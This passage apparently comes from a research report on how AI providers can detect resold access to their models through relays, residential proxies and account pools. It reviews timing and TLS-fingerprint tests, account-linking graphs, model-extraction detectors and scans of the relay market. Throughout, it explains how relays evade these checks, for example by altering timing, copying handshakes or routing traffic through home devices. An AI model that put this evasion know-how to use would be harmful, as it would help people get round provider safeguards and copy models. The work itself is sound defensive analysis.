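Xue and colleagues detected only about a fifth of individual proxied connections because many popular websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, often close to the proxy. But a single visit opens dozens of connections, and in over 70 percent of visits they detected the proxy from at least one of them. Prompts to an AI model would probably be harder for a network observer to time, because the model may take seconds to start answering and an observer who cannot read the traffic cannot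 easily separate that wait from the delay caused by distance. The provider avoids this problem by timing the TLS exchange, which finishes before the model receives the prompt.

### Rare proxies and repeated errors

Even with a low false positive rate, many of a classifier's flags can be wrong if few connections are proxied. Ali and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of proxied connections in their sample. With 10 proxied and 2,000 direct connections, their classifier caught all 10 but also flagged 4 direct ones, so 71 percent of its flags were correct. If only 1 connection in 10,000 were proxied, the original error rates would give about 98 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones in every million connections.

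A provider could wait to flag an account until it shows a gap on many connections. This would remove errors caused by momentary congestion, but some errors would recur on every connection. One of the two false positives in *CalcuLatency* came from an Indian mobile network where the pings failed and the probes did not get close enough to the phone. The provider might keep flagging that network's customers and become more confident in the error as it collected more data.

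Ali and colleagues' classifier may also have relied partly on differences in software to tell proxied connections from direct ones. The direct connections in its data all came from one scripted Chrome setup, while the proxied ones came from proxy customers running their own programs.

### Proxies that change their timing

Chiapponi and colleagues thought residential proxy services would struggle to hide the gap because the services run as ordinary apps on other people's devices and cannot change how the operating system sends its TCP replies. Ali and colleagues simulated a proxy that does not need to change those replies and alters only the timing of data it already handles. An earlier classifier by Huang and colleagues caught 99 percent of proxied connections without the altered timing and 8 percent with it.

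Ali and colleagues conclude that timing methods in general are fundamentally flawed, which is a broader claim than a result for one classifier. The test in *BADPASS* times a reply that the user's machine can send only after receiving a new message from the server. A proxy can delay that reply but cannot send it before the message has reached the user, so the test might hold up better than Huang's classifier did.

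Ali and colleagues instead compare the traffic entering a home device with the traffic leaving it, since a proxy has to send out roughly what it takes in. When the proxy altered its timing, their best model still caught 86 percent of proxied connections, though this fell to 63 percent when the proxy also broke its packets into different sizes. An internet provider can make this comparison because it sees both sides of the device, but an AI company can't, because it sees only the traffic that reaches its own servers. Ali and colleagues did not test their server-side classifier against altered timing, and they expect its accuracy would drop similarly.

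### Relays that send requests of their own

Every server-side test above assumes that the user's machine is at the far end of the encrypted connection. When a relay resells access to Claude, it opens its own encrypted connection to Anthropic, so the relay is at the far end instead. The relay's server therefore sends both the TCP and the TLS reply. If it is 12 milliseconds from the endpoint, both replies arrive after about 12 milliseconds, wherever the customer is.

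Chiapponi and colleagues note that their test also treats a connection as direct when it passes through a company firewall that decrypts traffic to inspect it. They considered it unlikely that residential proxy services would start decrypting traffic too, partly because customers would have to let a third party read and possibly alter everything they sent. Customers of an AI relay have already accepted that, because the relay has to open each request to replace the key. Xue and colleagues' study excludes proxies that decrypt traffic.

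For proxies that decrypt traffic, Chiapponi and colleagues suggest adding objects to a web page and timing the requests that the user's browser has to make to the server for them. This method doesn't work well for an inference endpoint that returns text to a program, because the relay can pass the text on without the customer's machine contacting the provider.

Coding tools might offer a partial substitute. A model often asks the tool to read a file, and the tool sends the contents back in its next request. The delay includes a round trip to the customer's machine, so a very fast reply would limit how far away that machine could be. A slow reply would be weak evidence of distance, because the tool may have been running a long command or waiting for the customer's permission. None of the four experiments tested this.

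A remotely operated laptop also passes the timing test, because it opens its own connections. The distance to the person controlling it might delay their keystrokes. An employer can record that delay on the laptop, but a model provider usually cannot.

Timing can still expose part of a relay's own network. If the operator sends requests out through residential proxies, the home device answers the TCP handshake, but the relay's server answers the TLS message. The TLS reply therefore takes longer than the TCP reply, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two machines. This delay gives the provider a reason to look more closely at the account, although it doesn't reveal where the customer is.

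Even that gap could disappear if the home device opens the encrypted connection itself, because both replies would then come from the home. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies* predicts that proxy services will load software onto home devices so that the devices carry out tasks themselves, and reports that some services in East Asia already do this.

### Handshakes that don't match the program

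A relay's new connection still carries the fingerprint of the program that opened it. This fingerprint is the list of encryption methods and optional features that the program offers when the connection starts.

JA3 and JA4 are two standard ways to turn that list into a short label. JA3 takes the TLS version, the encryption methods, the optional features (called extensions) and two lists concerning elliptic curves, and reduces them to a 32-character hash. The hash depends on the order of the items, so when Chrome started shuffling its extensions in 2023, one browser began to produce many different JA3 values. JA4 sorts the encryption methods and extensions before hashing them, so shuffling no longer changes the label. A JA4 label also begins with readable details such as the TLS version and the number of extensions.

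The label is useful when it doesn't match the software named in the request. Suppose a request carries the name and version of a coding tool that always opens connections with one JavaScript library, but the handshake matches a library for Go, a language common in server software. Some other program probably opened the connection and copied the tool's name from the original request. This check can work on a relay that sends new requests, where the timing test fails. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) studies a related signal, inconsistent web browser attributes that can reveal a bot.

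A company gateway can produce the same mismatch, because it opens a new connection and may pass on the original program's name. The provider can tell that there is a machine in the middle, but not whether a bank or a reseller runs it. A match doesn't prove that the connection is direct, since software can copy another program's handshake. Xue and colleagues write that China's national firewall once recognised Tor, an anonymity network, by its unusual list of encryption methods, and that Tor's developers responded by imitating ordinary browsers.

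Large groups of people also share JA3 and JA4 labels. Everyone running the same version of a program on similar machines may have the same label, so two accounts with matching labels may have nothing else in common.

### Address reputation and home connections

The oldest of these checks uses only the network address. Commercial databases record who owns an address, roughly where it is and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. A provider can treat a request from a known VPN server as riskier than one from a household.

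The recorded location may be wrong. Ramesh and colleagues found six VPN server addresses that the operator advertised as in Latin American countries. The servers answered pings from the American Midwest in 28 to 52 milliseconds, which was too fast for servers in those countries.

Residential proxies cause a bigger problem because their IP addresses belong to real homes. Proxy services pay people to run an app that shares their connection, or pay developers to build the sharing software into games and weather apps, often without clearly telling the device's owner. Ali and colleagues put Bright Data's network at over 72 million home IP addresses in 195 countries. A provider that blocks one of these addresses may also block the people who live there.

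An address used as a proxy may not have a bad record. Ali and colleagues ran Bright Data's app on their own devices and observed the traffic that strangers sent through them. Most of it went to ordinary sites such as shops, social networks and news pages, and half of the connections lasted less than about nine seconds. Security companies had flagged only about 5 percent of the sites, so a database built from abuse reports would have had little to record.

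In January 2026, Google moved to take down the domains of IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, and reduced the devices available to its operators by "millions", according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Paganini's *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* (2026) adds that Android's built-in app scanner began removing apps that contained IPIDEA's software. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google's security team had seen more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks use IPIDEA addresses in one week. That count covers hacking groups of many kinds and does not measure how much of the network's traffic went to AI services.

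Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) confirms the January action against IPIDEA and announces another in July, with the FBI and the network company Lumen, against the NetNut network. Taking down IPIDEA did not end the supply of home IP addresses. A takedown can still help every website at once, including AI providers, because it removes the proxies, so no provider has to work out which households to block.

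### Which tests have reached AI endpoints

All four timing experiments measured traffic to ordinary websites, not to an AI endpoint. Chiapponi et al. and Ramesh et al. set up their own web servers, and the other two teams used popular websites. The reported error rates are therefore estimates for web traffic, and a provider would have to measure the error rates on its own traffic before suspending anyone.

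Some differences are easy to predict. Business customers often call a model from rented servers, so a data-centre address is normal for them, and checking its reputation would be much less useful than on a consumer website. A program may also send hundreds of requests over one open connection, so the provider has only one TLS handshake to time. Where a cloud company hosts the model, only that company can take the measurement.

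*FP-Inconsistent* studies web bots, so it also gives no error rate for mismatched handshakes at an AI endpoint. Anthropic has, however, used address evidence in practice, in the distillation cases it traced to particular laboratories.

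## Experiments on telling users apart and linking accounts

A relay that hides where its customers are still passes on what they ask and when. A provider can use this information to look for several people behind one account or one operator behind many accounts, both of which are found in a busy pool.

Finding a second user on an account doesn't by itself show that the account is being resold. Moh, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding How People Share Passwords* that many systems assume one user per account even though sharing is common. In a survey for *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), about 95 percent of people who used streaming services with multiple profiles shared their accounts. That figure doesn't carry over to AI subscriptions, because streaming services offer profiles so that households can share. But an AI provider still has to distinguish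 a couple sharing one chatbot login from a reseller with forty customers, so it needs a rough estimate of how many people use an account.

### Impossible travel

The best-known check compares the places where an account logs in. If the second login comes a time *t* after the first and a distance *d* away, a single traveller must have averaged a speed of at least

*v* = *d* / *t*

Suppose an account logs in from London and, two hours later, from Singapore. The cities are about 10,850 kilometres apart, so one person would have had to average 5,425 km/h, roughly six times the speed of an airliner. A provider with a limit of 1,000 km/h would flag the two logins if they were less than about 11 hours apart.

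Address databases give only approximate locations, so a careful provider subtracts the possible error from the distance. If each location could be wrong by 300 kilometres, the speed in the example is still over 5,000 km/h. But with the same margin of error, two logins 400 kilometres apart within ten minutes would prove nothing, because both could have come from the same house.

Even a clear result shows only that the account used two distant network addresses. *Security, Password Scramble*, a University of Illinois help page, warns that switching a VPN on and off makes a user's location appear to jump, and it lists foreign phones on roaming as another cause of trouble. The university's system ignores logins from its own VPN. In *Personal VPN Policy Accessing University Applications* (2020), an Educause mailing-list discussion, staff at one university complained of "lots of false positives"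 from students' personal VPNs. *VPN abuse*, by the security company Red Canary, adds that the problem depends on how many people in an organisation use VPNs. None of these sources measured an error rate.

A relay that sends every request from one server avoids the check because its accounts never seem to move. The check is more useful for rented accounts that customers log in to directly, like those in the service Cheng described. It is almost useless for API keys, since a company's servers in London and Singapore may use the same key in the same second.

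### Overlapping sessions, hours and devices

One person can use a phone and a laptop at the same time, so two overlapping sessions mean little. The average overlap over a week is more informative. If each person keeps a session active for a fraction *p* of the week, *n* people acting independently will have *np* sessions active on average. Therefore

*n* ≈ average number of active sessions / *p*

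As a hypothetical example, if a typical subscriber is active for 5 percent of the week, or about eight hours, and one account averages 0.6 active sessions, dividing 0.6 by 0.05 gives an estimate of 12 people. But the formula measures usage relative to a typical subscriber, so one person who keeps three conversations going for 34 hours a week would produce the same estimate.

A single user's account usually goes quiet for several hours a day while its owner sleeps. An account with no quiet period for a month might have users in several time zones, or its owner might run automatic jobs. Checking for a missing quiet period also works poorly on a relay whose customers all live in China, because they mostly sleep at the same time.

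Counting devices has similar problems. One person may own a phone and two laptops, and a browser that deletes its cookies can look like a new device every day. Amsalem, a data scientist at Cisco who worked on password sharing at streaming services, began with three signs: distant locations in a short time, too many devices, and a marked change in the genres watched. Amsalem found from the data that one feature was not enough and that a detector had to consider many features and how they interact.

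### Counting people by their tastes

Changes of genre might reveal how many people use an account, without device or location data. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to detect shared accounts from film ratings alone. They assumed that a simple formula could roughly predict each person's ratings from the film's features and the viewer's preferences. A shared account should then need two sets of preferences to fit its ratings well, instead of the one that a single viewer needs.

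Their most accurate method starts by dividing the account's films at random between two imaginary viewers. It works out the preferences that best fit each viewer's films, then moves each film to the viewer whose preferences predict its rating better. It repeats both steps to improve the fit. Two viewers nearly always fit better than one, even on a single person's account, so the method counts the account as shared only if the improvement is large enough:

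*E*<sub>1</sub> − *E*<sub>2</sub> > *τ* (log *m*) / *m*

Here, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are the average squared errors with one and two viewers, *m* is the number of ratings, and *τ* sets how cautious the test is.

In a test on 272 real two-person households and the 544 individuals in them, the method gave a randomly chosen shared account a higher score than a randomly chosen single-user account about 77 percent of the time. On Netflix data, with 300 artificial households made by pairing strangers, the figure was 98 percent.

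The second result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the strangers from accounts that their own methods had already classified as having one user, which removed many of the confusing cases. Real couples may also have similar tastes, and the method did worst when two people's preferences were alike. Customers of a relay are usually strangers, so in that respect an account pool is more like the artificial households than like real couples.

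Among 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each, one version of the method labelled 17,558 as shared and a stricter version labelled 4,072. The true number was unknown. A provider with the same model and data could therefore report that either 32 or 7 percent of its heavily used accounts were shared, depending on the threshold it chose.

Prompts contain more information than star ratings, but each person's prompts also cover a wider range of subjects. One person might ask a chatbot about a tax return, a rash and a Python error in one evening. The film experiment gives no error rate for that kind of account.

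### Typing rhythm and writing style

People differ in how long they hold each key down and how long they pause between keys. *Account-Sharing Detection Through Keystroke Dynamics Analysis* (Hwang, Lee and Cho, 2009) proposes using these timings to find shared accounts. The method assumes that one person's timings form a single cluster when plotted, so an account with several clusters probably has several users. This avoids a problem with ordinary identity checks, which compare a typist with an earlier sample from the owner. That sample may already contain several people's typing if the owner shared the account from the first day.

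Researchers usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. A hypothetical system with an equal error rate of 5 percent would wrongly reject a genuine user who logged in 200 times a year about ten times. Published rates are hard to compare because few studies use the same measures and datasets, according to *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024).

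Recent systems need less typing to learn a person's rhythm. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) reports that TypeFormer, a neural network that works on any text rather than a fixed password, needs as few as five earlier sessions. The paper also reports no known published work on how such a model's accuracy on fixed passwords changes as the earlier samples get older. This gap matters for counting users because the typing of one person with a new keyboard or an injured hand might form a second cluster.

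Typing rhythm is mostly useful to employers and chat websites, which can record individual keystrokes. An inference endpoint receives only the finished prompt, with or without a relay, so it can't measure the rhythm. An employer could compare typing on a company laptop with the employee's earlier typing, though remote-control software may alter the gaps between keys, and staff may reasonably object to having their keystrokes recorded.

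A user's writing style still reaches the provider through a relay because it is in the text of the prompts. A provider could compare spelling, punctuation, common words and language across an account's conversations. But prompts are often short, and much of a programmer's prompt is pasted code or text added by the coding tool.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, provides some indirect evidence from an experiment on detecting copied models. A small language model rewrote maths questions in the style of real chatbot users, and a classifier accepted only 7.9 percent of the rewrites as genuine. This shows that a program can detect clumsy machine imitations of users in general, which is much easier than telling two real users apart. Khilar did not test whether style can link accounts.

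### Linking accounts in a graph

To find one operator behind many accounts, a provider can draw a graph in which each account is a node and lines connect accounts linked by evidence, then look for clusters. The following example uses seven accounts and invented figures. A shared payment card or device scores three points, near-identical prompts two, closely matching activity two, and a shared network address one. The provider draws a line between two accounts if their points total at least three.

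| Accounts | Shared evidence | Points | Line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card, activity | 5 | Yes |
| B and C | Device, prompts | 5 | Yes |
| C and D | Prompts, activity | 4 | Yes |
| D, E and F | Network address | 1 for each pair | No |
| F and G | Payment card | 3 | Yes |

To compare the activity of A and B, the provider divides the day into ten-minute periods. A is active in 40 of them, B in 50, and both in 30. At least one is active in 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 periods, so their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. This measure is called Jaccard similarity. In this example, the provider awards the two points if the similarity is 0.5 or higher.

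A, B, C and D form a cluster, even though A and D have no evidence in common. F and G form a pair, perhaps because a parent pays for a student's account. E isn't linked to any other account. If the provider ignores clusters of fewer than four, it reviews only the first group. But if it also links accounts on a single point, all seven merge into one cluster, because D, E and F use the same university network. F and G would then be included in a resale investigation, even if their only connection is that a parent pays for a student's account.

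### Synchronised accounts at Facebook

Facebook has used this approach on a very large scale. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which targeted accounts that spread spam, installed rogue apps or inflated follower counts. SynchroTrap counts two accounts' actions as matching if they involve the same object, such as a network address or a page to "like", and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It adds up the matches over a week, calculates each pair's Jaccard similarity and connects pairs above a threshold.

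In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. The system ran on five parts of Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand and confirmed at least 99 percent as malicious in each part. SynchroTrap found about 564,000 of the accounts using login records, the application most relevant to shared AI access, and Facebook's other systems had missed 552,000 of those.

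These figures show that the flags were usually right, but not how many malicious accounts the system missed. The team also screened out small clusters. In their experience, almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious. A relay pool with a few dozen accounts, which Lenhard described as typical, would be much smaller.

Attackers can make their accounts less synchronised. Cao and colleagues argue that this costs money, and they calculate an upper limit on how many accounts could act through one address without matching too often. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in a week. With 168 one-hour windows, it is about 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> accounts, so it has no practical effect. The argument about cost is more persuasive, since an operator who leaves accounts idle to avoid a match gets less use from each one.

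A spammer wants many accounts to do the same thing before a deadline, but a relay's customers want different things, and the relay's software may use one account while another is idle. Two accounts used in turn could have low similarity over ten minutes but high similarity over a whole day, so a provider would have to use traffic from known relays to choose its time windows.

### Detectors for copied models

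Some researchers study model extraction, in which accounts collect a model's answers in order to copy it, for example by distillation. Their detectors look at what accounts ask, so the detectors could still work after an operator has removed every shared card and address.

PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) examines one account at a time and measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one. Ordinary users' distances should follow a bell-shaped curve, while a program that generates queries systematically should produce a different pattern. The method was designed for image classifiers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that on text it flagged 49.0 percent of attackers and 51.6 percent of ordinary users, so in its original form it could not tell the two apart. SEAT, a later method that looks for pairs of similar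 queries in one account, caught 15.0 percent of attackers and flagged 14.3 percent of ordinary users.

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector examines a batch of traffic that may come from many accounts. A language program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the new batch with past traffic:

*M* = *S*<sub>new</sub> + *S*<sub>past</sub> − 2*S*<sub>between</sub>

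*S*<sub>new</sub> and *S*<sub>past</sub> are the average similarities between prompts within each batch, and *S*<sub>between</sub> is the average similarity between prompts from different batches. If the two batches cover the same subjects in the same proportions, *M* is close to zero. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

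In tests with 1,500 prompts per batch, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of ordinary batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from an attack, 93.7 percent of batches when the share was a tenth, and 59.0 percent when it was a twentieth. In a separate test on five of the datasets, with a twentieth of the prompts coming from an attack, the detection rate fell from 74.4 percent with 1,500 prompts per batch to 1.2 percent with 100.

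The detector can therefore detect an attack spread over many accounts, provided the attack makes up enough of the combined traffic. But it flags the batch as a whole and does not identify the accounts responsible. It also depends on past traffic that is free of attacks. When 5 percent of the past prompts came from attackers, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7 percent.

Khilar repeated the comparison on logs of real chatbot conversations, using past weeks to set the alarm level for later ones. On these logs, Liu and colleagues' method produced false alarms 11.6 percent of the time instead of the intended 1 percent, and caught 60 percent of the easiest campaigns. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues took their ordinary test batches from the same collections as their past traffic, while real users' interests change from week to week.

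Khilar's best detector also tries to identify the colluding accounts. It measures how each account's topics differ from the previous month's traffic, then looks for a group of accounts whose topics differ in the same direction, even if each differs only slightly. Khilar ran the finished detector once on 17 weeks of traffic that had not been used to design it, with 50 colluding accounts mixed into each week's real ones.

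The detector caught campaigns made of maths questions in every week, with false alarms in 1.9 percent of tests. Tests on individual accounts had caught essentially none of these campaigns during development. When half of each colluding account's prompts were ordinary, the detector still caught between 50 and 96 percent of campaigns, depending on the setup. It caught only 4 percent when campaigns consisted entirely of real people's prompts, half of them about maths, although maths prompts make up only about 1.5 percent of ordinary traffic.

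| Method | What it examines | Attacks caught | False alarms | Queries spread over many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | One account's queries | 49.0% of attackers | 51.6% of ordinary users | Each account contains only a small part of the evidence |
| SEAT | Similar queries in one account | 15.0% of attackers | 14.3% of ordinary users | The same weakness |
| Liu and colleagues | A batch from any number of accounts | 93.7% of batches at a one-tenth share | 0.3% of batches, but 11.6% in Khilar's retest | Can work, but doesn't name the accounts |
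| Khilar | Groups of accounts | All weeks for plain maths campaigns | 1.9% of tests | Works for large groups; unproven for small ones |

Khilar's result has a serious limitation for large providers because the colluding accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of each group tested. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, no detector caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms near the target. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, a pool of 50 would be 0.05 percent of the total.

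The detector also reacts to unusual topics. When ten accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, as a company might when comparing models, the detector raised an alarm every week. The prompts don't distinguish such a company from a competitor copying the model.

Evading detection did make some campaigns' answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, and those that avoided every detector improved the model at most 42 percent as much as a detectable one did. The test used one very small model and one maths benchmark, so the figure may not hold for a well-funded laboratory.

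### Why relays are harder to find

A relay's prompts come from real customers, so they may look exactly like other users' prompts. Khilar gives a limit on detection in this case. Suppose an innocent group that behaves like the relay appears in a fraction *π* of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction *α* of weeks. The provider can then detect the relay in at most *α*/*π* of weeks, because any test, however sensitive, would flag the innocent group just as often when it appears. If such a group appears one week in five and the limit on false alarms is 1 percent, the provider can detect the relay in at most 5 percent of weeks.

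Real relays may not match ordinary users that closely. One relay account might contain fragments of forty people's conversations, which an innocent account rarely would. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

A small difference might become clear over time. On average, the best possible test needs about ln(1/*α*)/*D* weeks, where *α* is the chance of a false alarm and *D* measures how much the campaign's weekly scores differ from ordinary ones. If *α* is 1 percent, ln(1/*α*) is about 4.6, so detection would take about nine weeks if *D* were 0.5 and about 46 weeks if *D* were 0.1. Either may be too late to stop distillation.

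Khilar suggests that the provider could also intervene by slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts, as it would if software were managing a pool. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it took twelve weeks and flagged an innocent team with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time.

Combining prompt comparison with other evidence looks more promising. Khilar's comparison of prompts recovered 96 to 100 percent of a campaign's accounts when other evidence had already identified 30 percent of them. The test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had, so real results would probably be worse. Still, if a shared payment card links fifteen accounts in a campaign of fifty, comparing prompts could help find the other thirty-five.

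### Most accounts are innocent

Pool accounts, like proxied connections, are rare, so wrong flags can outnumber correct ones here too. Take an invented provider with 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are in pools, and a detector that catches 90 percent of those. It correctly flags 22,500 accounts. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,975,000, that adds 99,750 innocent ones. The share of flags that are correct is

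22,500 / (22,500 + 99,750) ≈ 18%

With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector flags 9,975 innocent accounts, and about 69 percent of its flags are correct. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent while leaving false positives at 1 percent would increase the share of correct flags only from 18 to 20 percent.

A second check can help much more. If it also catches 90 percent of pool accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's, then 20,250 pool accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones would be flagged by both. About 95 percent of the accounts flagged twice would therefore be pool accounts. In practice the errors are often related. A company gateway can trigger the session-overlap check, the device count and the prompt comparison for the same innocent reason, so three flags on it may be little stronger evidence than one.

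The calculation also shows why false alarm rates from different experiments are not interchangeable. Khilar's 1.9 percent is the rate for groups of accounts examined for a week, not for individual customers. A provider that ran the test every week would still get false alarms regularly. In simulations on the 17 later weeks, about a quarter of 16-week runs with no campaign included at least one false alarm.

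### AI agents and rules built for people

Many of these checks assume that a person types the prompts, which isn't true when an account runs AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, sending new requests without waiting for its owner. A developer might start eight agents before going to bed, and by morning the account would have eight overlapping sessions, no quiet period and thousands of requests. The session formula would give an estimate of dozens of users. If the agents run on rented servers in different countries, the account would also fail the impossible-travel check.

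Agents can make unrelated accounts look connected too. Thousands of customers may schedule a job for nine o'clock, and many may rent servers from the same cloud company, so their requests match in time and network address. A popular coding tool adds the same long instructions to every user's prompts. A provider that compares prompts has to remove this shared text first, or it will link everyone who uses the tool.

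A provider could compare agent users with one another instead of with people who chat. This would reduce false positives, but it would also make a high-volume relay account stand out less, because the other accounts in the comparison would also be active all night. The provider would need to know which requests came from agents. Labels attached by the software can help, although a relay can copy or remove them.

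Content may remain more useful than timing, because eight agents working for one developer often share files, project names and a goal, while forty relay customers usually do not. But a freelance developer with eight clients also has unrelated projects, perhaps in several languages, and none of the experiments above measured how often a detector would mistake such a developer for a reseller.

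## Measurements of the relay market from outside

Researchers outside the AI companies have counted relay servers, compared prices, read the software and bought access to test the answers. Each method measures a different part of the market, and none directly counts the people who reach a provider's model through someone else's account.

### Counting the servers

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a security company. Markovic reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later passed 80,000. Of the relays in the first count, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. One developer publishes both programs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

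An internet scan sends a connection request to a very large number of addresses and records the responses. Researchers can usually recognise web software from small details, such as the title of its login page, the files that page loads, the wording of an error message or a status page at a fixed address. They note these details on a known copy of the program and search the scan records for servers that share them. They need a combination of details that no other program has, or they will count unrelated servers.

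A match shows that a server runs the program, but not who uses it. A developer could install sub2api to reach a single subscription from two computers. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) says that companies normally use such gateways to store repeated AI queries and cut costs. Team Cymru therefore examined 100 of the servers and found that they were relaying traffic, mostly from China, to large Western AI services. Cimpanu does not say how the researchers chose these servers. If they were a random sample and all of them were relays, fewer than about 3 percent of the full set would probably be something else.

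Sub2api's sponsors are better evidence of its main use. Markovic reports that the program's GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 relay businesses, 7 residential proxy companies and 2 dealers in AI accounts. A company that wanted a tool for its own staff would have little reason to choose one with these sponsors, though it might because the software is free.

The scan also misses relays whose operators put their servers behind a content delivery network. Such a network receives visitors' traffic on a website's behalf, so the scan finds the network's machine instead of the relay's. Poison Claude, the relay that Okta investigated, used Cloudflare this way. Okta located the real server, at a hosting company in Mumbai, only because the operators had left a second web address unprotected.

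The growth from 10,867 to over 80,000 could mean that there are many more relays, that Team Cymru searched more widely, or that relays changed addresses. If 10,000 relays each moved to a new address every week, a running total would pass 80,000 in the eighth week even if no new relay opened.

Another difficulty is that sub2api and its predecessor account for 99.5 percent of Team Cymru's first count, while Lenhard found mostly one-api and, about a quarter as often, new-api. The difference may arise entirely because a scan detects only the programs it is designed to detect. The programs may also do different jobs. Sub2api turns subscriptions into access that other software can use, as an account pool does, while Lenhard tracked the shops that sell to the public. If many shops buy from pools, the two counts describe successive stages of the same trade, and adding them would count some requests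 twice.

The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. An AI provider would therefore gain little by blocking one host, and would also block that host's legitimate customers. Blocking individual relays is more practical, and Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected providers. Blocking those addresses would not help with relays that send their requests through residential proxies.

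### What 58 to 1 can show

Team Cymru also measured how much data passed through 304 of the relays, which ran on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, and over eight days in late August those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic reports that the upload volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not confirm distillation or any other abuse.

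Ordinary programming work can produce the same ratio. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a coding tool sends the whole conversation again at every step, including its own instructions and the files it has read. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined 17 sets of public instructions from three coding tools: Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each set began with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens of text that was the same every time. (These tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and have nothing to do with login tokens.)

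Suppose the first request contains *P* tokens, each answer has *r* tokens, and each step adds *a* tokens to the conversation. After *n* requests, the ratio of tokens sent to tokens received is

[*P* + *a*(*n* − 1)/2] / *r*

With *P* = 5,000, *r* = 300 and *a* = 1,000, a session of 26 requests gives a ratio of 58. The table compares this session with other uses, and all its figures are invented.

| Use | Tokens sent | Tokens received | Ratio |
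|---|---|---|---|
| A maths question with a long worked answer | 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| The first request in a coding session | 5,000 | 300 | 17 to 1 |
| The whole session of 26 requests | 455,000 | 7,800 | 58 to 1 |
| A short summary of a long report | 29,000 | 500 | 58 to 1 |

The comparison is rough because Team Cymru measured bytes. A model usually sends its answer in many small pieces, each with a label that adds to the download. The same session would therefore have a lower ratio in bytes, and reaching 58 to 1 would take a longer session or larger files. Developers who let an agent work for hours have such sessions.

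The simplest kind of distillation, in which a program asks short questions and collects long answers, would produce a ratio far below 58. But a laboratory that wanted to copy how Claude writes software would run coding sessions, and its ratio would look like any programmer's. The figure is therefore some evidence against simple question-and-answer collection on these relays, but it barely helps determine whether anyone was collecting coding sessions.

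The amount sent to Anthropic may be more informative than the ratio. If the 17 relays belonged to the group of 304 and the figures cover the same eight days, the 81 gigabytes sent directly to Anthropic were about 0.6 percent of what customers uploaded. The rest must then have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other AI companies, to a cloud company that hosts Claude, through residential proxies, to another relay or to a cheaper model.

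### Prices and suppliers

Written descriptions of the market explain where relays get their accounts, which a scan cannot show. Lenhard describes four layers. At the top, merchants sell bulk-registered accounts, along with virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Pool operators buy and combine these accounts. Relays add a website, billing and customer support, often through WeChat groups, and sell to the fourth layer, the users. Qian, who relied partly on informal conversations, adds suppliers of foreign phone numbers and engineers who study Anthropic's software for changes in its checks. She found that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if a provider shuts down one relay, the merchants and customers can switch to another.

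Qian lists several sources of these accounts: the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gave new accounts, unused allowances that subscribers resell, and discounts for companies and universities. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost an operator almost nothing, but she could not determine what share of the accounts these make up. Google's researchers found that some sellers also use keys stolen from businesses, as reported in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

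Reported prices vary widely. Qian gives a usual rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of official usage, with discounts of 70 to 90 percent. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays that Lenhard tracked had median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 percent. He also cites a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which he describes as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent. The figures work out to 0.13 yuan, or roughly two US cents, for each dollar of official usage. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong post, gives a higher price on the most reputable relays, where a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 cost $7.50. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.20.

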